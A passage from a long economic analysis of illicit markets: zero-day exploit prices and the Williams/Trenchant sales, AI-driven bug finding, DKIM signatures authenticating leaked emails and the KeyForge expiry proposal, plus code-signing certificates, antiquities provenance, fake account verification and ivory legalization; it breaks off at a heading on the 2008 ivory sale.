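The biggest offers come from brokers outside the Western market. Operation Zero, a company in St Petersburg, advertised payouts of up to $20 million. *Treasury sanctions Russian zero-day broker accused of buying exploits* (2026) reports that Advance Security Solutions, based in the United Arab Emirates, offered the same maximum when it launched in 2025.

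### What documented deals paid

Hacking Team's leaked email shows much smaller sums. The company bought three Adobe Flash exploits from the same Russian seller, for $45,000 in 2013, $40,000 in 2014 and $39,000 in 2015. The deals were not exclusive, so he could sell the exploits again. Flash was notorious for its many flaws, so a scarcity premium would be unlikely. Three purchases from one seller can't establish a trend, but they show that offers for phone exploits could rise sharply while prices elsewhere in the trade did not.

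*Confirmed Historical Prices* estimates that brokers pay 30 to 70 per cent of the maximum they advertise. This estimate is doubtful because the compilation includes among its confirmed sales a $95,000 Windows exploit that, according to Tsyrklevich, Hacking Team apparently never bought.

The Peter Williams case shows more clearly what Operation Zero paid. Williams sold the Russian broker exploits stolen from Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris, which had intended them only for the United States government and selected allies. According to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), he received $1.3 million for eight exploits. That averages $162,500 each, less than one per cent of the $20 million maximum.

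At least one of Operation Zero's advertised prices led to a contract for a similar sum, which makes its offers look more serious. *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the individual contracts, which the newsletter Zero Day found in the court record. Williams agreed to sell his first exploit in 2022 for about $240,000. In December 2023, he signed a contract for $2 million, which the court document called "consistent with a public bug bounty" Operation Zero had advertised that September. The last contract, in June 2025, was for $500,000.

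The average is low partly because Williams sold components, each of which may have been only part of a chain, whereas a $20 million offer is for something far more complete. The contracts also delayed much of the money. He was generally to receive one payment once the broker confirmed that the code worked and more if it kept working. Of the $500,000 in the last contract, $300,000 was due at the start and the rest in two later instalments. In another deal, he promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Zero Day adds that the $1.3 million may cover only the initial payments, so he could have earned more.

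Williams told the FBI that two of the tools were worth about $35 million to Trenchant. That is $17.5 million each, more than a hundred times what he received per tool on average. Prosecutors used the figure as the company's loss, but the court later awarded $10 million, which suggests the figure may be too high. Part of the gap still makes sense, because Trenchant could sell one tool to several allied agencies and had a reputation and a support team behind it, while Williams sold under a false name to a broker that had to test everything first.

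Williams did not get lasting exclusivity for his buyers, either. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026) confirms that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. A broker can sell the same exploit many times, unlike an ounce of cocaine, which is gone once somebody uses it.

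### Does a high price mean that hardening works?

A rising price could be good news, because attackers have to spend more on each attack. It could also be bad news, if the money attracts researchers, thieves and brokers who would otherwise have done something else. The number of attacks should help distinguish rising costs, which would make attacks rarer, from rising demand, which would make them more common.

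Google counted 100 zero-day flaws that attackers are known to have used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). The annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years, while offers for the best exploits have risen. At first glance, hardening has raised prices without shrinking the trade.

But the totals count flaws rather than attacks, and longer chains use more flaws. The number of exploited flaws in mobile devices fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025. If each attack had needed only one flaw in 2024 but three in 2025, the number of attacks would have fallen from nine to five. That is an extreme case, and Google's researchers also recovered more complete chains in 2025 than before. Still, the number of exploited flaws can rise while the number of ways into a phone falls.

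Browsers provide the clearest sign that hardening works. They accounted for less than 10 per cent of exploited zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022, even though brokers now offer millions for browser exploits. Higher prices and less use are what one would expect if these exploits had become harder to make. Charrier and colleagues add that attackers have become better at hiding, so some of the apparent decline may be due to exploits that Google did not detect.

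Some exploitation shifted to other products. In 2025, software and equipment made for businesses accounted for 43 of the exploited flaws, or 48 per cent, the highest share so far. Many were in security and networking devices, including *edge devices*, which connect a company's internal network to the internet and rarely run software that can detect intruders. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* calls flaws in edge devices significantly underpriced for the access they give. Spies who can enter a company through a cheap flaw in its firewall don't need an expensive one in its employees' browsers. Looking only at the protected product would exaggerate the success, as looking only at the protected species would when a wildlife ban leaves another out.

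The high price of phone exploits has also encouraged buyers to share them through commercial surveillance vendors, which spread the cost of an exploit over many customers by selling finished spyware. According to a price list leaked in 2016, NSO Group charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones. A government could thus monitor ten phones for $1.15 million, less than the $1.5 million the broker Zerodium was offering that year for a single iPhone exploit chain. In 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-day exploitation to surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

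Exploits can also remain useful to others after their first owner no longer needs them. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) describes a collection of iPhone attacks that a commercial surveillance operation was using at the start of 2025. The kit then moved to a government-backed group, and by December it had reached profit-seeking criminals in China, who probably could not have afforded to develop the 23 exploits themselves. Nobody has established how the kit changed hands.

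Attackers can also avoid development costs by stealing exploits. Hardening software makes exploits more expensive to build but no more expensive to steal, so theft becomes more profitable as their price rises. North Korean hackers have been trying to steal exploits from researchers since 2022, and Chinese groups broke into technology companies in 2025 to take source code that could help them find new flaws.

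Williams earned over $2.25 million from his job during the years of the thefts, and he kept selling even when he knew that the FBI was investigating. We can't know whether a lower price would have stopped him. Prosecutors blamed greed, while his lawyer and family told the court about depression and money troubles. But nobody would have offered him $2 million for an exploit that any competent programmer could write in a week. The harm may also go well beyond his employer's losses. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* quotes the chief prosecutor as saying that buyers had likely used the tools against numerous victims.

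Hardening seems to have made direct attacks on browsers and phones more expensive, and probably rarer than they would otherwise have been. But it has not reduced the total number of exploited flaws that Google sees. The profits also give thieves and resellers a reason to spread the attacks that remain.

### Whether bounties undercut brokers

Software companies compete for the same flaws by paying *bug bounties*, rewards for reporting a flaw so that the company can repair it. Pesoli and colleagues report that Google paid a record of more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40 per cent more than in 2024.

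A bounty can be worth more to a researcher than a much larger offer from a broker. Suppose a researcher has found a flaw for which the software's maker will pay $100,000 immediately. A broker offers $500,000 for a reliable attack, but developing one would take another $120,000 of work. If the chance of completing the sale before somebody repairs the flaw is 40 per cent, the broker's offer is worth 0.4 × $500,000 − $120,000, or $80,000, on average. Even a researcher who cares only about money should therefore take the bounty.

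The same bounty sets a floor under brokers' prices. To compete, the broker in this example would have to offer more than $550,000. Governments that still want the flaw will pay the difference, so a company that increases its bounties can help drive up the price it is competing against. The company's users are still better off if fewer flaws go to attackers.

The market evidence is thin. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that exploit prices in one criminal market matched or exceeded those in legitimate markets. This is consistent with a price floor, but it could also mean that criminals value exploits highly. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* reports that larger bounties made n-day exploits scarcer on underground forums. Many sellers moved to access-as-a-service, in which they break into a company themselves and sell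 the access, often for more than the exploit would have brought.

The benefit of a bounty also depends on *bug collisions*, in which separate researchers find the same flaw. If a company repairs 100 flaws, it stops five attacks if attackers already know about five of them, and thirty for the same spending if they know about thirty. RAND studied collisions partly to help governments decide whether to report the flaws they hold or keep them for their own use. DeSombre Bernsen says collisions are becoming more common because most of the world uses products from a few large companies. Each repair is therefore more likely to disable somebody else's exploit, and buyers have less reason to pay for exclusivity.

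### How AI changed the supply in 2026

AI systems made software flaws much easier to find in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then credited a later Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in a single version, 180 of them high-severity. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources.

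Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws, and which kinds they find. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, so its effect on exploit prices depends on which of them acts first.

Defenders have an advantage because they can use an imperfect finding. They need to understand a flaw well enough to repair it, while an attacker needs something that works secretly against a real target. But defenders must also check what the AI reports. Pesoli and colleagues give the cost of a confirmed flaw as

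C = (G + V) / (N × s)

where G is the cost of generating the reports, V is the cost of checking them, N is the number of reports and s is the share that turn out to be genuine. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 reports for $10,000, checking each one costs $200, and 5 per cent are genuine. Each of the 50 confirmed flaws then costs $4,200. If the AI were free, the cost would fall only to $4,000. But if the AI supplied good enough evidence to bring checking down to $20 a report, it would fall to $600. Somebody still has to write, review and release each repair, and volunteer-run projects in particular may receive reports faster than they can handle them.

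As more software flaws are discovered, exploit sellers' secrets last less time. Claudia d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, calls an exploit a "half-day" if the software's maker does not know about the flaw but AI systems are searching the software so heavily that somebody will probably find it soon. Buyers still want these exploits but have to assume they will stop working early. D'Antoine, whose firm Margin Research works in this field, expects the market to swing quickly between too much supply and too little.

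Lasting access can become more expensive even as individual exploits get cheaper, if each exploit works for less time. Suppose AI cuts the cost of building the earlier three-flaw chain from $450,000 to $90,000, but defenders using AI cut its life from a year to two months. A spy agency that wants access all year would now need six chains, at a total of $540,000, or 20 per cent more than before. A criminal who needs to get in only once would pay $90,000, or 80 per cent less.

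Even one-time access can do great damage. In 2025, a group that claimed to belong to the CL0P extortion gang sent threats to executives at many companies after intruders exploited flaws in Oracle's business software. The intrusions began weeks before Oracle released a fix.

The premium for merely knowing about a flaw is probably shrinking faster than an exploit's other premiums, especially in popular software that AI companies and the software's own makers constantly search for flaws. Exclusivity is also losing value there, since a buyer can expect to have it only briefly. Reliable, tested attacks should keep more of their premium as long as a failed attempt can expose a whole operation. Exploits for products that few people search or that owners are slow to patch should also keep more of theirs, although exploits for easy targets can stay cheap, as those for edge devices have.

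AI may even lead buyers to pay more for exploits found without it. d'Antoine asks what happens to an exploit's value if its finder used a hostile third party's tools. The same worry applies to any outside AI service, because a company that can read its customers' work could learn about the flaw before the buyer does. A government paying for secrecy therefore has a reason to prefer a researcher who worked by hand, or with a model running on the researcher's own computers.

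## Proof of genuineness: stolen emails, signed software and documented antiquities

The buyer of a zero-day exploit can run it to see whether it works, and brokers do so before they pay in full. A buyer of stolen emails can't test them this way, and anyone can type a convincing fake in a few minutes. The person who supposedly wrote an email also has good reason to deny it.

The economist George Akerlof described the same difficulty in the used-car trade in 1970. Sellers know which cars are bad, or "lemons", and buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars keep their cars rather than accept that price. The average car on sale is then worse, and buyers offer still less. This *lemons problem* hurts honest car dealers, but it protects the victims of theft in a market for stolen secrets.

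### What proof is worth to a thief

Suppose a buyer values a genuine stolen file at $100 and a fake at nothing. If a share q of the files on offer is genuine, the buyer will pay at most 100q dollars for a file that nobody can check. With proof, the buyer will pay up to $100, so

value of proof = 100 − 100q = 100(1 − q)

If three files in ten are genuine, q is 0.3. An unproven file then sells for $30 and a proven one for $100, so proof is worth $70. A thief who spends $50 breaking into a mailbox loses $20 by selling an unproven file but makes $50 by selling a proven one.

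Without proof, the price may fall below $30. Thieves will not keep spending $50 to earn $30, so genuine files stop arriving, q falls, and buyers offer less for what remains. In the extreme case, only fakes are left and nobody buys anything.

The example assumes that buyers compete until they pay a file's full expected value, that they don't mind risk, and that thieves always get in. It also assumes that forgers can make a fake file for almost nothing but cannot fake the proof. The most important assumption is that buyers have no other way to check. In practice, a newspaper can ask whether a meeting mentioned in an email took place, and buyers may have some trust in a seller who has supplied genuine files before. If such checks had already convinced buyers that nine files in ten were genuine, an unproven file would sell for $90. The theft would be profitable even without proof, which would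 add only $10.

When q is 0.3, proof changes a thief's decision only for mailboxes that cost between $30 and $100 to break into. Cheaper ones are worth robbing without proof, and more expensive ones aren't worth robbing even with it.

In blackmail, the buyer is the victim, who already knows whether the email is real, so the amount they will pay depends on whether other people would believe it. If exposure would cost the victim $100 and readers believe 30 per cent of unproven emails, the victim will pay up to $30 to keep the email private. With proof, the limit rises to $100. The $70 difference is the value of *deniability*, the ability to disown a message because nobody can prove it is genuine.

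### What a DKIM signature proves

DKIM, the anti-spam standard from the start of this report, supplies such proof by accident. A mail server that uses DKIM keeps a private cryptographic key secret and publishes the matching public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names.

For each outgoing message, the server computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It then hashes this fingerprint together with details such as the sender, date and subject, and signs the result with the private key. The receiving server looks up the public key and checks that the signature matches.

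A valid signature shows that a server with the domain's private key signed this exact text and date. It doesn't show who typed the message, because an administrator, or anyone who stole the key, could sign one in a user's name.

The receiving server needs this proof for only a few minutes, but anyone with the message and the public key can repeat the check until somebody works out the private key. Virus Bulletin's *Weak cryptography keys allow others to add valid DKIM signatures* (2012) reported that a mathematician in Florida had cracked Google's 512-bit key within 72 hours and put a valid google.com signature on an email of his own. Google moved to keys of 1,024 bits or more, which nobody is known to have cracked this way. That stopped the forgeries but also meant a signature on a stolen email would remain good evidence for many years.

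Jon Callas, who helped write the standard, has publicly called this lasting proof an unintended design flaw, according to Specter and colleagues.

### The Podesta emails

In October 2016, WikiLeaks began publishing emails that hackers had taken from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Fortune (2016) reported that one email quoted a paid speech in which Clinton spoke of needing a "public and a private position" in politics.

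Campaign figures suggested some of the emails might be fake. Donna Brazile, a Democratic official, said this of one that appeared to give Clinton's team a debate question in advance. Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016), a blog post by the security researcher Robert Graham, showed readers how to test the claim. Graham downloaded the email and found the signature from hillaryclinton.com was valid. When he added "MAKE AMERICA GREAT AGAIN" to the top of a copy, the check failed. He offered one bitcoin, then worth about $600, to anyone who could forge an email that passed. He also posted the campaign's public key so people could still run the check after the campaign replaced it.

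Tim Kaine, Clinton's running mate, raised similar doubts about an email from July 2015. According to the email, a man named Bob Glennon kept assuring two senators that Clinton had already chosen Kaine. Carroll (2016) reported in *Are the Clinton WikiLeaks emails doctored, or are they authentic?* that Graham had verified this signature too. Levine (2016) independently confirmed the result in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, a discussion among cryptographers. So nobody had altered the email, though Glennon's story could still have been wrong.

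Most of the collection was harder to check. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks* tested nearly 23,000 of the emails. Despite the headline, about a quarter passed and another quarter failed. Tampering can cause a failure, but so can a mailing list adding a line to the message or the public key no longer being available. Many of the remaining emails presumably had no signature.

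The verified emails made the others more believable, because they showed that the thieves had access to the mailbox. They could also have helped a forgery pass as real. Susan Hennessey, a former lawyer for the National Security Agency, told Carroll that altered documents are easy to slip in among thousands of real ones. Signatures also cannot show whether emails are missing, so a thief can mislead readers by leaving out a reply that changes the meaning of a conversation.

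The campaign might have exposed a forgery by publishing the original, but experts told Carroll that disproving one email might lead readers to take every email it had not disproved as real. General doubt was more useful to the campaign than a specific rebuttal, and each valid signature removed some of that doubt. In an earlier draft of their paper, Specter and colleagues said that signatures had directly contradicted some party officials' denials.

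Some cryptographers questioned how strong the proof was. Levine noted that the hackers had tricked Podesta into giving up his password and that nothing suggested a break-in at Gmail. Callas (2016), replying in the same discussion, agreed but pointed out that signing keys had long been stored on mail servers exposed to the internet. Anyone who had copied a key could have signed and backdated any message. The checks therefore prove a little less than Graham's bet implied, although there is no evidence that anyone had the keys.

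DKIM probably did not cause the leak. Specter and colleagues concede that the leak might well have happened without it, because journalists will go to great lengths to check emails from a presidential campaign. In the earlier example's terms, q was already high. Signatures matter more for emails that no newspaper would spend a week checking, such as those in most of the 3 billion Yahoo accounts that hackers compromised in 2013.

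### Signatures in later leaks

Journalists now routinely check signatures, and the Associated Press has released a tool for doing so. Bloomberg News (2025) used signatures, other technical data and outside sources to test thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. It strongly authenticated some of them and found no meaningful evidence of fakery, but it did find signs that someone had deleted some emails.

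The DKIM signatures were valid on about 45 per cent of the messages from 2013 to 2022. The share rose from about 20 per cent in 2013 to nearly two-thirds in 2020, as more mail providers adopted DKIM. A thief who breaks into a mailbox today can therefore authenticate much more of its contents than a thief could a decade ago.

In March 2026, the group Handala published photographs and emails from the personal account of Kash Patel, the FBI director. Engadget's *Kash Patel's personal email account was accessed by hackers linked to Iran* reports that the news site TechCrunch used signatures to link several of the emails to Patel's account. Many of the records appeared to be more than ten years old, according to Fortune (2026). The signatures were only part of the evidence, since the photographs were also persuasive and the FBI confirmed the breach.

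### Why changing the keys is only half a solution

In 2020 Matthew Green, one of the three designers of KeyForge, asked Google to change its signing keys every few weeks and publish the old private keys. Anybody could then forge a signed email from an earlier month, so the signature on an old stolen email would no longer prove the email was genuine. Spam filters would work as well as before, because they check messages on arrival and would no longer accept the old keys.

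Changing keys without publishing the old private ones does much less. diziet (2023), in *DKIM*, points out that a news organisation could save each public key while it is in use and keep verifying emails with it after the provider replaces it. Google used one key from 2012 to 2016, and in 2020 Graham verified a 2015 email with a saved copy.

ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) describes a much larger collection. DNS does not let anyone list all of a domain's keys, so a searcher has to know each key's label. ZK Email, a group that builds tools that use email signatures, gathered about 4,500 labels from users' inboxes and public lists and tried them on a million domains. The search found about a million keys and cost $360 in computing time.

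ZK Email can recover some public keys that nobody saved. In RSA, the usual signature method, a checker raises the signature to a known power and divides the result by n, a number from the public key. If the signature is valid, the remainder equals the message's fingerprint.

Suppose the known power is 3, and two emails have the fingerprints 2 and 3 and the signatures 18 and 42. For the first email, 18³ is 5,832, and subtracting the fingerprint leaves 5,830. For the second, 42³ is 74,088, and subtracting the fingerprint leaves 74,085. Both results must be multiples of n. The largest number that divides both is 55, which is the missing n. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the method is the same.

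The recovered key is good evidence only if at least one of the two emails comes from a mailbox that the suspected forger did not control. Otherwise the forger could have invented a key and signed both emails with it. ZK Email compares emails from many users and has recovered many old Gmail keys this way. It hopes journalists will use the archive to check old leaks, and lawyers have already asked for keys.

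A provider that wants old emails to be deniable therefore has to publish its private keys, because it cannot rely on its public keys being forgotten.

### How KeyForge makes signatures expire

Frequent key changes are awkward for a large provider. Administrators often make them by hand, and a mistake can stop an organisation's email. Other servers also keep copies of DNS records, so a new key takes time to reach everyone. KeyForge avoids this by keeping one public key in place for two years while the private keys under it expire every 15 minutes. It works as follows:

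1. The provider creates a master private key and publishes the matching public key. From the master key it can derive a key for each year, from that a key for each month, then for each day, and finally for each of the 96 quarter-hours in a day.
2. When somebody sends an email, the server signs it with the key for the quarter-hour that will be under way 15 minutes later, and names that quarter-hour in the message.
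3. The receiving server checks the signature and makes sure that it has not expired.
4. Five minutes after the quarter-hour ends, the sender's provider publishes its private key. From then on, anyone can forge an email with that signature.

A signature therefore stops being proof 20 to 35 minutes after the email is sent, depending on when in the quarter-hour that happens.

The layers of keys keep the published list short, because anyone can derive the keys for shorter periods from the key for a longer one. By noon on 20 May of the first year, 13,392 quarter-hours have expired, but the provider needs to publish only 71 keys to cover them: four for the finished months, 19 for the finished days of May and 48 for the quarter-hours of that morning. Specter and colleagues calculate that a flat list would average 4.5 megabytes over the two years, while four evenly divided layers would need about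 4 kilobytes.

Specter and colleagues tested the 15-minute limit on Podesta's emails. Of 48,246 messages with usable times, 47,349 (about 98 per cent) arrived in under 12 minutes. The other 2 per cent are a problem because a message that arrives after its key has expired looks like a possible forgery. Some servers delay mail from strangers to discourage spammers, so they suggest allowing an extra 17 minutes the first time a server sends mail to a new domain.

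They built two versions of KeyForge, which differ in their underlying cryptography, and measured them on one core of a 2017 laptop.

| Method | Size of signature | Emails signed per second | Emails checked per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DKIM (RSA-2048) | 256 bytes | 1,075 | 19,966 |
| KeyForge, first version | 98 bytes | 2,932 | 298 |
| KeyForge, second version | 160 bytes | 17,197 | 7,541 |
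| Ed25519, a newer signature without expiry | 64 bytes | 27,001 | 9,781 |

KeyForge signs faster than ordinary DKIM and adds less data to each message, but it checks signatures more slowly. The first version is 67 times slower at checking, taking about 3 milliseconds an email. By comparison, reading and hashing an average email from the Podesta collection took about 10 milliseconds. A receiving server also has to download 2 to 3 kilobytes of extra key data a month from each domain that sends it mail.

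Part of KeyForge's advantage over RSA comes from its newer cryptography. Ed25519 has smaller signatures than either version of KeyForge and is faster on both tasks. Expiry therefore adds a little to signature size and computing time.

A provider that promises to publish its keys might forget to do so. The same paper therefore proposes an alternative, TimeForge, which replaces the signature with a proof that either the sender signed the message or whoever made the proof has an official timestamp from after the expiry time, without revealing which. Once later timestamps are public, anyone can make such a proof without the provider doing anything. But TimeForge needs 841 bytes a message and checks only 43 emails a second on the same laptop.

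Neither system protects against a thief who watches a mailbox continuously and publishes each email within minutes. To address this, Specter and colleagues add a service that lets users request forged emails addressed to themselves. A thief in the account could have requested any email that arrives there, so publishing one proves only that the thief has access. Nobody can use the service to send spam to others, but it requires extra messages between servers. Specter and colleagues consider the basic KeyForge more realistic.

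### Who would lose the proof

Journalists would lose the most. Without signatures, they would have found it much harder to test Brazile's denial, and readers had a legitimate interest in whether a candidate had seen a debate question in advance. Reporters could still interview people, compare dates and look for other copies, but this takes time and rarely produces the same certainty. An organisation that leaks genuine documents anonymously would also be harder to believe.

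Courts would lose less, because they can order a mail provider to hand over records that may show it checked the signature when the message arrived. People who want a contract to be provable can also sign it deliberately with software made for that purpose.

The surviving records also limit deniability. A newspaper that trusts an employee of the receiving provider could still confirm a stolen email using that employee's copy of the server logs. KeyForge protects against strangers who have only the email, and most email thieves are strangers.

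Publishing old signing keys could also hurt victims of forgery. At present, somebody accused of writing an ugly email can demand to see its signature. After the provider publishes the old key, a forger can add a signature that passes the check, and readers who do not know that the key is public may take it as proof. The victim can explain why the signature is worthless, but some readers may not listen.

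One of DKIM's designers, commenting on Green's proposal, called lasting proof a nice unexpected benefit and doubted that the thieves who took the Podesta emails had known DKIM existed. That doubt is a serious objection to the economic argument, because proof can encourage a theft only if the thief, or somebody paying the thief, expects to use it. Signatures changed what readers believed about the leaks described here, but there is no evidence in these cases that anyone paid more for a signed email or broke into a mailbox because its contents were signed.

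The case for letting DKIM proof expire is stronger if it rests on what happens after a theft. Someone whose private emails have been stolen is better off if the thief cannot prove they are real, whether or not DKIM had anything to do with the theft. Most users never asked for permanent proof and do not know that their email provider supplies it.

### What providers have done since 2020

diziet released version 1.0 of dkim-rotate, a free program that changes keys and publishes the old ones, in August 2023. It also adds a line to each email warning readers that the key will become public. Emails remain provable for a few days after sending, far longer than under KeyForge, but the rest of the mailbox becomes deniable. An earlier version had run on diziet's own mail system for a year without trouble.

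Large providers have only partly adopted the practice of changing their signing keys often and publishing the old private keys. diziet tested messages from Fastmail in mid-August 2023. The signature on an email from 31 July was still valid, but one from 22 July failed because Fastmail had withdrawn the key. This suggests that Fastmail changed keys every two or three weeks, but it wasn't publishing its old private keys, so anyone who had archived the public keys could still verify the emails. Gmail changed its keys less often. ZK Email's description from October 2024 uses a Gmail key dated June 2023 as its example, although an industry group recommends changing keys at least every six months.

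If Patel's email provider had published its old private keys, TechCrunch could not sensibly have relied on the signatures in his emails. Six years after Green's request, a thief can still prove that the contents of many stolen mailboxes are genuine.

### When the mark itself is for sale

Nobody can move a DKIM signature from one email to another, but other marks of trust can be attached to goods that do not deserve them, and people buy and sell those marks separately.

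In the earlier example, unproven goods sell for $30 and proven ones for $100, so someone with a fake would pay up to $70 for a mark that made buyers treat it as proven. But if enough cheats do this, buyers notice. Once only 80 per cent of marked goods are genuine, a marked item sells for $80, and the mark is worth only $50 to a cheat. Honest sellers also lose $20 on every sale. A trade in false marks therefore limits itself to some extent, by making real marks less useful.

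Software can also be signed. A company that publishes Windows programs can buy a *code-signing certificate*, which lets it sign them, from a firm that first checks the company's identity. Windows is less likely to flag signed programs as suspicious. Unlike an email signature, which covers one message, a certificate can be used to sign any number of programs, including malicious ones.

In *Issued for Abuse* (2018), Kozák, Kwon and colleagues examined the underground trade in these certificates by following four leading sellers and collecting recently signed malware. Earlier research had found malware authors stealing certificates from real companies or applying for them directly. By 2017, buying from an underground seller had become more important than either method. Part of the demand came from Microsoft's SmartScreen, which protects users by warning them about programs it does not recognise.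 Those warnings also make a certificate worth more to somebody who wants to avoid them.

The firm that issued a certificate can revoke it, which limits its value to criminals. If a gang pays $1,000 for a certificate, it costs them $20 a day if it works for 50 days, but $500 a day if the issuer revokes it after two. The issuer also has to backdate the revocation, because Windows may otherwise go on accepting a program with a trusted timestamp from before the revocation date. Before it can do any of this, the issuer has to learn of the abuse, which may take longer when the gang signs only a few programs with each certificate.

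An ancient vase with records showing that it left its country of origin long ago is much less likely to be loot than one without such records. In *Market Responses to Court Rulings* (2016), Beltrametti and Marrone studied auction prices around court decisions that made it riskier to buy antiquities of doubtful origin. After the rulings, buyers paid a premium for pieces with documented *provenance*, the record of where an object came from and who has owned it.

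The premium on documented antiquities can be a sign of success. Suppose a collector would pay $10,000 for a vase that nobody could reclaim, and a court ruling creates a 30 per cent chance of losing an undocumented one. The undocumented vase is now worth $7,000, so a looter gets $3,000 less than the seller of a documented vase, and looting becomes less profitable. This works only while papers are hard to fake, because a looter would now pay a forger up to $3,000 for a false history.

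Sellers can also use genuine documents to pass off wild animals as captive-bred. Indonesia has protected wild green pythons while allowing breeders to export snakes born in captivity, and a buyer abroad cannot tell the two apart. Lyons and Natusch traced snakes from where hunters caught them to the breeding farms, and estimated in 2011 that at least 80 per cent of the green pythons Indonesia exported each year came from the wild. The export papers were genuine but falsely stated that these snakes were born in captivity. An inspector would have had to check whether the farm could breed as many snakes as it sold, because testing the documents for forgery would not have revealed the fraud.

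On social media, the mark of a genuine user is often a phone number. Many platforms text a code to check that a new user has a phone, and sellers of fake accounts offer to receive the codes. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge published an index in *Science* that tracks the price of this service across hundreds of platforms. Over the year to July 2025, a fake verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain.

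At those prices, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $49,300 in Japan and $1,000 in Britain. The researchers link the high prices to expensive SIM cards and strict identity checks. High prices are useful here because they make a large network of fake accounts expensive to run. Prices also rose before national elections, by about 12 per cent for Telegram accounts and 15 per cent for WhatsApp accounts. This could have happened without any platform tightening its rules, since campaigners who want to look like local voters may have been buying more accounts.

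### Who can check a mark, and for how long

These marks differ in ways that help predict who will gain from them.

| Mark | Who can check it | How long it stays convincing | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DKIM signature | Anyone with the public key | Many years | The mail provider, by publishing the private key |
| KeyForge signature | Anyone | 20 to 35 minutes | Nobody has to, once the provider publishes the key on schedule |
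| Code-signing certificate | Any Windows computer | Until it expires or the issuer revokes it | The issuer |
| Antiquity's ownership papers | Specialists, slowly | Indefinitely | Nobody with general authority |
| Captive-bred papers | Officials, if they inspect the farm | Usually one shipment | The government that issued them |
| Phone-verified account | The platform | Until the platform closes it | The platform |

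A mark of genuineness helps a thief most when strangers can check it. If only the receiving mail server could verify a DKIM signature, DKIM would still stop spam, but the signatures wouldn't make a stolen mailbox easier to sell. This restriction is difficult in email because messages often pass through several servers, and the sender may not know which is last. KeyForge instead limits how long a signature can serve as proof, since every honest server along the route finishes checking within minutes.

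Limiting how long a mark of genuineness lasts helps less when the mark itself is for sale. A criminal with a code-signing certificate may need it for only one afternoon. Revoking certificates quickly helps more, especially if buyers cannot predict when it will happen. Just as a seller of fake accounts has to replace those that platforms close, a dealer whose certificates often fail after a day will lose customers or have to cut prices.

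But cancelling a mark can hurt honest users. When an issuer revokes a certificate, the named company's real software may stop installing. When a mail provider publishes an old key, a whistleblower loses the same proof as a blackmailer. How long a mark should last depends on who needs to be convinced. A mail server checks a message within minutes, but a buyer may need to check a vase's history decades later, and a signed news photograph is of little use if readers cannot verify it next year.

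## Legal supply, substitutes and fakes as ways to lower the premium

The measures described so far raise the premium by making a good scarcer, more desirable or easier to prove genuine, so doing the reverse should shrink it. A government can sell a legal version of the restricted good, a company can offer a substitute, or fakes can fill the illegal market until buyers stop trusting sellers' goods. Each approach can backfire if it makes the original more popular or easier to smuggle.

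### How a legal sale can increase illegal trade

Imagine that smugglers sell 1,000 kilograms of ivory a year at $200 a kilogram. For every $1 the price rises, poachers supply 2 kilograms more and buyers want 3 kilograms less. A government now sells 100 kilograms legally to people who would otherwise have bought from smugglers. The illegal price falls to $180 and illegal sales fall to 960 kilograms. The legal ivory displaces only 40 kilograms because the lower price attracts other buyers. In general,

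fall in illegal sales = Q × s / (s + d)

where Q is the size of the legal sale, s is the extra amount poachers supply when the price rises by $1, and d is the amount by which buyers cut back.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, derived a version of this formula and added two effects that work against it. People who avoided ivory under the ban may start buying it once they see it sold legally, or may mistake smuggled pieces for legal ones. Smuggling may also become cheaper because smugglers can pass off illegal ivory as legal (*laundering*).

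| | Illegal price per kg | Illegal sales | Spending on illegal ivory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legal sale | $200 | 1,000 kg | $200,000 |
| After it, if nothing else changes | $180 | 960 kg | $172,800 |
| If it also adds 150 kg of illegal demand at every price | $210 | 1,020 kg | $214,200 |
| If it instead lets smugglers supply 100 kg more at every price | $160 | 1,020 kg | $163,200 |

In the last row, the price has fallen by a fifth and smugglers take in less money, yet poachers kill more elephants. A lower price after a legal sale therefore does not prove that the sale worked. Prices are easier to interpret when no legal sale is under way. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that ivory prices had fallen while supply was also declining, which suggests that demand had fallen.

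Laundering did happen in China, where every legal ivory carving larger than a trinket had to have a card with its photograph. Hsiang and Sekar quote a journalist who found that dealers sold carvings without their cards, then reused the cards for similar carvings made from smuggled ivory. The photographs were too small to tell the carvings apart. Dealers also began to trade the cards, much as criminals trade code-signing certificates.

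### The 2008 ivory sale

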